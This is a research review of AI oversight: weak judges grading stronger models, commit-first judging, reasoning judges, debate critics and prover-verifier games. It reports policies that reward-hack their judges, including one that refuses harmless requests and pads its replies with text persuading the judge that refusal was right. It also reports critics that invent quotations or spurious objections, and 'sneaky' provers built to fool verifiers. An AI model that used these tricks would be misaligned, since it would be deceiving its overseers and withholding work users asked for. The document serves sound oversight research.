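Apart from the stories, nearly all the comparisons of judges that involve training use arithmetic, which is an odd way to test for missing knowledge. A GSM8K problem, like the picture sum, contains every number needed to solve it. Wang's judges therefore differed mostly in how well they could spot mistakes they had the means to detect. By contrast, an overseer who has never studied medicine cannot find a wrong diagnosis by rechecking the reasoning.

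The benefit of a larger overseer may depend on the kind of task. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compares reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. Policies trained with the larger one did consistently better on mathematics, science reasoning and programming. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they scored higher when training used few responses per question, but their scores fell more as that number grew. On AlignBench, policies trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Benchmark scores can fall for many reasons, so these results don't measure exploitation, but they do suggest that a result from arithmetic may not hold for questions of fact.

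The gap could also matter more for factual knowledge, because a policy with a good knowledge of the subject might learn which facts the overseer is unsure of and make errors only on those. A policy that guesses makes all sorts of errors, including some that the overseer recognises. Wang's small policies had no subject knowledge that they could use in this way.

Zhou's TruthfulQA run used factual questions, but the policy made few errors on them. The policy also judged its own answers, so the run can't show what an overseer who knew fewer of the facts would have approved.

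## Can an overseer make up for missing knowledge by thinking harder?

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write questions and mark models' answers, then checked whether AI judges agreed with the marks. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after a year and $9,000 at the end. The model has to work out the cost of the lease in her accounts for 2023. Accounting rules allow her to spread the total evenly over the lease because telephones are cheap items. That makes $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months that fall in 2023.

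Suppose one model answers $7,000 because it counted eight months, and another answers $3,000 because that is what Abigail paid in 2023. An overseer can catch the miscount by counting from April to December. But it has to know the accounting rule to reject $3,000, and redoing the sum won't reveal that rule.

Missing text has the same effect. In an example from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge shown only this reply found no error in any of three attempts. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

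The same reply would have been correct with different passages. A judge that can't see the passages reads the same words in both cases, so it must approve them with the same probability. For such replies, its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, however long it thinks. Only outside knowledge can help, such as a suspicion that articles about building work usually mention prices.

### Answering before judging

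Zhou's main judge had all the information it needed and could solve 93% of the school mathematics problems, yet it came to approve about nine in ten of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to "anchoring", in which seeing the policy's answer influences the judge's own view of the problem. Zhou proposes making the judge commit to its own answer first and approve the policy's answer only if the two match exactly.

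This limits how often the judge can approve a wrong answer. Write A for the policy's answer, S for the judge's answer, and s for the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. If A is wrong and S matches it, then S is wrong too. Such matches can't be more common than the judge's own errors, so

F = P(S = A, given that A is wrong) ≤ P(S is wrong, given that A is wrong) = 1 − s

where F is the false positive rate. Zhou calls this the independence bound. The inequality holds even if the judge has peeked at the policy's answer. Independence matters because it lets a developer measure s by having the judge solve the problems alone. A judge that has peeked may make errors that it would not have made alone.

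The bound is about 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems. After the policy had trained on the judge's ordinary scores, Zhou compared three ways of judging on a sample of 128 problems.

| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer shown | 89% |
| Solve the problem itself, then score | 71.9% |
| Write down its own answer, then compare | 1.2% |

The policy's answer was visible in all three cases. A Llama judge improved similarly, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to commit first.

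Zhou argues that the judge told to solve the problem itself cannot have done so independently, because 71.9% is far above 7%. The difference of 0.649 corresponds to at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information passing from the policy's answer into the judge's. But this holds only if the judge solved each problem before scoring, and it had little room to do so if it had the same 256-token limit as the ordinary scoring judge.

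Zhou also says that the successful version differed only in making the judge commit to an answer first, but it probably differed in other ways too. The judge committed to the correct answer 97% of the time, whereas the same model was right on only 20 to 30% of problems when it had to answer without reasoning, so it must have been able to reason before committing. The verdict also depended only on whether the two answers matched, so a persuasive solution couldn't affect it. The experiment is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't separate the effect of committing first from the effect of more reasoning.

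In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Zhou then used its verdicts as the training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its false positive rate below about 1%. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

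### When the overseer cannot solve the problem

A judge that never looks at the policy's answer is in effect an answer key, and about 7% of the entries in Zhou's key were wrong. The guarantee weakens as the key contains more errors. In an invented example, a policy gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and the judge is equally accurate on both sets of problems.

| Judge solves | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Wrong answers accepted if one judge error in ten matches |
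|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 56 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 36 | 4 |

The bound protects the judge that solves 93% of the problems but is almost useless for the one that solves 10%, which could accept 36 of the 40 wrong answers. If that judge's errors rarely match the policy's, it will accept few wrong answers, but it will still reject 54 of the 60 correct ones. Training on its verdicts would be harmful, because on every problem that the judge gets wrong, a correct answer earns no reward and the policy can win approval only by making the judge's mistake.

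How often errors match depends on the task and the models. When a question has only two options, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, two wrong answers always match, and a judge that guesses accepts half of the wrong answers. Errors are also more likely to match when the policy and the judge are the same model. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, and the difference was especially large when a judge used its own answer as the reference.

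A judge's overall accuracy can also make the bound look safer than it is, because the bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. This hardly matters in Zhou's experiment, where the policy failed about 80% of the problems. Even if all the judge's errors fell among those, the bound would rise only from 7% to about 9%. But suppose a stronger policy gets 95 problems out of 100 right and the judge gets 93. The judge could fail on all five problems that the policy gets wrong, and the bound would then be 100%. The two are likely to fail on many of the same hard problems, so a judge that is nearly as good as the policy may have little protection against the policy's wrong answers.

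Zhou repeated the programming experiment, with 16 programs per problem, and had the judges sketch their own solutions first. Whether this helped depended on the judge's ability. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the gap between approval and the true pass rate fell from 38 points to 23. For one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. Results were similar when the judges wrote complete programs.

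### Judges that reason about the answer

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer that a judge could write down in advance. The judge can still think before scoring, but it has to think about the response in front of it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether thinking before scoring makes a judge harder to exploit.

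The researchers treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored responses from 0 to 9 across a wide range of instructions, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the large judge's written reasoning and score, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps. The large judge then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

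Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason ended up severely reward hacking. Its score from the small judge approached 9, while its score from the large judge rose and then fell. Training against a bigger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the large judge's scores kept rising, slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the scores eventually declined, though less severely than without reasoning.

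The researchers then varied what the judges had learned. The table shows agreement between the small and large judges as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 means their scores always match and 0 means they agree no better than chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the large judge | Result of training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
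| 8 billion, reasoning not copied from the large judge | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 8 billion, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | more severe reward hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8 billion, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | better, but below the full version |
| 8 billion, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | large judge's score kept rising |
| 4 billion, full reasoning | 85.9 | large judge's score kept rising |

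More reasoning helped only when the judge had learned to reason by copying the large judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone agreed with the large judge almost as well as one that had copied its reasoning (85.1 against 85.9). Yet policies exploited it much as they exploited judges that did not reason. This may help explain why Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges usually trained worse story-writing policies.

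The large judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each instruction without seeing a response. Zhou suggests that committed rubrics might extend the commit-first idea to open-ended work. Liu's result counts against relying on rubrics alone, although the researchers tested them only with a judge that did not reason.

Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the most successful policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused ordinary, harmless requests and added text designed to convince the judge that refusing was right. The large judge, with about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target the trick.

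GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, showed the same weakness when it judged responses for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares each response with a baseline model's. The policy won about 90% of the comparisons on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also relied on text aimed at the judge. It won 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to the scores of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

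The rising scores therefore did not mean that the policies had improved. The small judges probably copied the large judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit the large one. Other policies had not scored well with the large judge because they exploited weaknesses found only in their own small judge.

An overseer doesn't need specialist knowledge to see that a refusal is not the essay a user asked for. The large judge had all the facts it needed and reasoned at length before giving a score. Its failure shows that more thinking doesn't reliably protect an overseer even from errors that thinking could catch, at least when the overseer starts from the policy's own text.

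### Judges grade best what they can answer

The finance questions test a judge that does lack the answer. Krumdick and colleagues collected 160 of them, plus 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer. Five of the models also served as judges. They reasoned before every verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts, so these judges were already thinking fairly hard.

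The researchers split each judge's results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The figures below are for GPT-4o and use Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task, and GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two, own answer correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
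| Choose the better of two, own answer wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mark one answer, own answer correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark one answer, own answer wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer. The other four judges also did worse on questions they couldn't answer, and one of them, Phi-4, did slightly worse than chance when choosing between two answers. Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer brought its agreement back above 0.8, so its poor judging came mainly from not knowing the answer rather than from the questions being harder to mark.

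Giving a judge its own answer as the reference resembles Zhou's commit-first procedure and had a similar result. GPT-4o judged better on questions it could answer and worse on those it couldn't. But two of the other judges were slightly better at grading single answers when given their own wrong answers than when given no reference.

A small judge given an expert's answer can do better than a larger judge without one, as Qwen2.5-7B did compared with GPT-4o. A model's answer can also help if people have checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answer, and 0.69 with an answer written by an expert. With a subtly wrong reference, agreement fell to 0.21, mainly because judges rejected correct answers that disagreed with the reference. Flawed references are easy to find. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference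 answers that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or contained faulty reasoning.

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) used swapped reference answers and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they already believed. This can help when the reference is false, and Krumdick's judges occasionally approved a correct answer this way. But a true reference is most useful when the judge's belief is false, and the judge may ignore it then too.

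### Showing the overseer the source

Kumar and colleagues tested how well three judges could tell whether claims agreed with their source documents, both with and without access to those documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

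With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. This suggests that a short, well-chosen extract could be enough for a hurried overseer, as long as the policy doesn't choose it. Michael and colleagues' consultants could mislead judges by omission.

A reference answer can be a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, the judge did no better with only a correct reference summary (0.552) than with neither the reference nor the article (0.565). Giving the judge the article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries can include different facts, so a difference from the reference is weak evidence of an error. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

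Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its answers using the judge's reports. In a test of instruction-following, the model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. Revising on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task lowered that share to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any feedback, its answers met 87%, and when they gave it a list of the requirements it had actually missed, its answers met 90%. Hiding the whole task from the judge is extreme, but advice from a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much.

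These results come from a company's preprint, and only 32 of the 81 predictions its authors tested met the numerical targets they had set in advance. But the source made a large difference, and a similar one for each of the three judges, so this finding probably doesn't depend on those details.

### Letting the overseer search

A judge with a search engine can look for a missing fact itself, without anyone having to supply a reference or a source. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges web search for factual claims and a way to run code. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

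For long factual answers, the researchers inserted errors into one answer of each pair. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt, and search raised this to 81%. With a fuller prompt, which among other things asked it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without search, and adding search brought only 2 more points. GPT-4o evidently knew many of the relevant facts already but had not used them, so it could catch most of these errors with more work. Search might help more on subjects that the judge doesn't know.

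Running code made a much bigger difference. On hard programming problems, the judge with the fuller prompt preferred the correct program only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, but code execution raised the figure to 72%. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the low score arose because the judges favoured the style of models like themselves. A judge could work out what a program does by tracing it line by line, so the tool mostly replaced effort, although it also produced evidence unaffected by the program's style.

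Tools did little to help judges on 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Judges with tools chose the correct answer only around 56% of the time, and judges given the fuller prompt without tools did better than any of them. The researchers also inspected 30 mistakes that tool-using judges made across their experiments. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without the tools, though 6 of those concerned whether a model should have refused a request, which no search could answer.

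Search also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because an overseer that doesn't know a subject must still judge which source to believe. The language model itself decides whether the pages it finds support a claim, and nothing else checks that decision.

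## Can a second strong model supply the missing knowledge?

An overseer that lacks knowledge could get it from a model that has it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed doing this through debate. In a common version, one model answers a question, a second model (the critic) argues against the answer, and the overseer accepts or rejects the answer. The first model earns a reward if the overseer accepts it, and otherwise the critic does.

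In the picture sum, the pupil added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. If a critic writes that the total is 41, the marker only has to check one addition instead of searching the whole solution for a mistake. If critics usually expose errors like this, wrong answers stop earning approval and the policy gains more by being right.

A second strong model can supply the missing knowledge only if it can find the error, can show it to an overseer who knows less, and gains more by exposing real errors than by inventing them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explicitly assumes that models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) offers some evidence for this. It reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques, and that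 increasing model size improved critiques more than summaries.

The reward does less to keep the critic honest. In the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, if a share r of the judge's verdicts favoured the answer, the critic received a reward of 1 − r, whether or not the answer was right. It was therefore rewarded as much for talking the judge out of a correct answer as for exposing a wrong one. The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end.

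A critic that wins only by exposing real errors can win no more often than the policy is wrong. If the policy is right 95% of the time, an honest critic can win at most 5% of the time, and any further reward has to come from misleading the judge. The incentive to mislead therefore grows as the policy becomes more accurate.

### Training against a critic

When Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics policy alone, it learned to exploit its weaker judge. In the debate runs, the same model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role, and trained in both roles at once. The critic saw the problem and the solver's visible solution but not its private reasoning.

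| Reward in training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)), but the gain was only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate figure also pools four runs with different word limits or instructions.

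With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when the policy trained alone, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. This matters more than the extra 2 points to a developer who has no answer key and can't see when to stop training.

The solver didn't learn to pose as the judge and approve its own work, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the judge's verdicts.

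Despite these benefits, accuracy took longer to peak, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable and only half of each batch trained the solver. The critic apparently had to keep learning too. In preliminary runs where the critic did not train, the policy did no better than when it trained alone.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, letting the solver answer its critic helped a weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict, but not the ordinary judge. The weakened judge stayed reliable longer with a critique than without one, and longer still when the solver could reply. With that reply, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

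A stronger model's arguments partly made up for having a weaker judge, but it isn't clear that they did so by explaining the mathematics. When the critic invented quotations, the solver responded with bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after reading both sides than after reading only the critic's side.

### Critics that win without finding an error

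Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the judge favoured long ones. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a short limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

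A solver can improve under a judge that makes more mistakes because training compares the solver's answers with one another. Suppose the critic's objections cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but they still earn three times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result in a run where they told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable, but the solver soon stopped following its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary debate.

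Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in the concurrent experiment could already solve most of the easier problems, and the judge could already mark most of them correctly. They think this is why the researchers handicapped the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In that setting, a critic has few real errors to expose that the judge would miss, so it can gain more by inventing some. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods. Kenton and colleagues' own critic also exploited the judge until they limited its words, so restrictions on the critic may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

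Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convey it to a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers available and the solver frozen. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdict, but progress was slow when the reward depended on whether the judge reached the right verdict after hearing it. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the critic evidently had knowledge that it couldn't easily pass on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

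The judge's task may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed step doesn't prove the answer wrong. After accepting the critic's point, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

### Which judges benefit from a critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques without training any models. A stronger model attempted programming problems or puzzles that require working out the rule behind a set of grids. A critic using the same model could then agree or disagree with the solution, so it didn't have to object to a correct one. A weaker model judged the solution. For comparison, the same judge also heard the solver defend its answer without a critic.

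They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, "correct" or "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each verdict, accept or reject, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of 0.41, because it never catches an error.

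| Task | Solver and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20b (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
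| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Only the three large gains are statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for a developer who uses the verdicts as a reward, because each false positive rewards a wrong answer.

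The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which judges benefited. The first two programming pairings have almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points), but only one improved. The third has a larger gap, 13.2 points, and did not improve.

Elasky and colleagues instead propose two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then trace what the program does with it. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. The judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, we can't tell from the experiment whether meeting one would have been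 enough.

The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, and the researchers have already changed how they describe it. After adding a set of mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. In their earlier paper, they reported that a judge's raw capability did not predict the result. Both accounts could be right if checking a critic's claims takes a certain minimum of ability. But if there is such a threshold, the weakest overseers, who most need a critic's help, would benefit least.

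A single critique brought almost all the benefit, and further argument, including rebuttals, made no measurable difference to how well the judges did. This is compatible with the result from Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, because rebuttals may matter more during training, when the critic is learning to mislead.

### Training the answer to be easier to check

Another approach is to change the answer so that a less capable overseer can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. The prover is the model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores them. The game proceeds in rounds:

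1. The verifier trains on solutions with known answers and learns to score correct ones above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong ones.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models go back to their original parameters, and the next round begins.

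The sneaky solutions are meant to teach the verifier about tricks that would otherwise fool it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, which anyone can catch by redoing the multiplication. In the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 15 × 5 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader can find the error only by checking the solution against the question.

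The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only to get correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. Training with a small verifier therefore made solutions easier for people to check, although the verifier never learned from human verdicts on them.

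But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as when it trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. They tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions to be easy to check, without changing the answers. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate and the originals 57.0%, while a version of the older method reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. They also note that their version of the older method didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its poor result.

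The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were again hard to check and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't do the task at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these two sizes.

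This method teaches the prover to lay out its reasoning, but it does not give the overseer any missing knowledge. Training both models requires known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope the prover will also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

### Claims that the overseer cannot check

A clear layout and an honest critic help most when the overseer can check the decisive step. In the accounting question about Abigail's telephone leases, a critic could object to the answer of $3,000 because accounting rules let her spread the total over two years. The policy could reply that the rule doesn't apply here. An overseer who has never studied accounting would then have to choose between two confident claims.

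Such an overseer can still learn something from the fact that the critic objected. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is wrong is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

If the critic objects to every answer, this probability falls back to 50%, and the overseer learns nothing from an objection. Concessions disappeared in Kenton and colleagues' runs, which suggests that rewarding the critic for every rejection encourages it to always object. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no such reward, so their decision to agree or disagree could itself be informative.

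*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges on matters of fact. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. One copy always defended the false statement, so the judges could learn nothing from the disagreement itself. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

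| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant, but those for the other two are not. A separate group of people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

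People clearly improved after reading the debates, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished at only 58%. The group that heard a single model finished about 9 points lower. Both groups were small (about 92 and 80 people, judging by the reported percentages), so the difference could easily be chance. The debates seem to have corrected some false beliefs without bringing people close to expert judgement.

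The title's contrast between people and models is also less clear than it sounds. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from the debate and more to lose. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, a model told to believe something false isn't ignorant in the way a person is, and may keep the belief because it was told to. Gemma's result is the most worrying for automated oversight, because this small judge was usually right before the debate and no better than guessing after it.

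An outside check can give the overseer more to rely on than the debaters' word. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that in the experiments with hidden stories, debaters can use certified quotes from the text, which give the judge some ground truth. Quotes alone didn't stop consultants from leaving out the sentence that settled the question, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. This could also work for the accounting question if the critic cited the relevant rule and a program confirmed the wording. The overseer would still have to trust the source and decide whether the rule applied to telephones.

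The debate and the certified quotes help only if the critic knows the fact. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues each used one model as both solver and critic. If a model has learned a false accounting rule, a second copy has probably learned it too and would find nothing wrong with an answer based on it.
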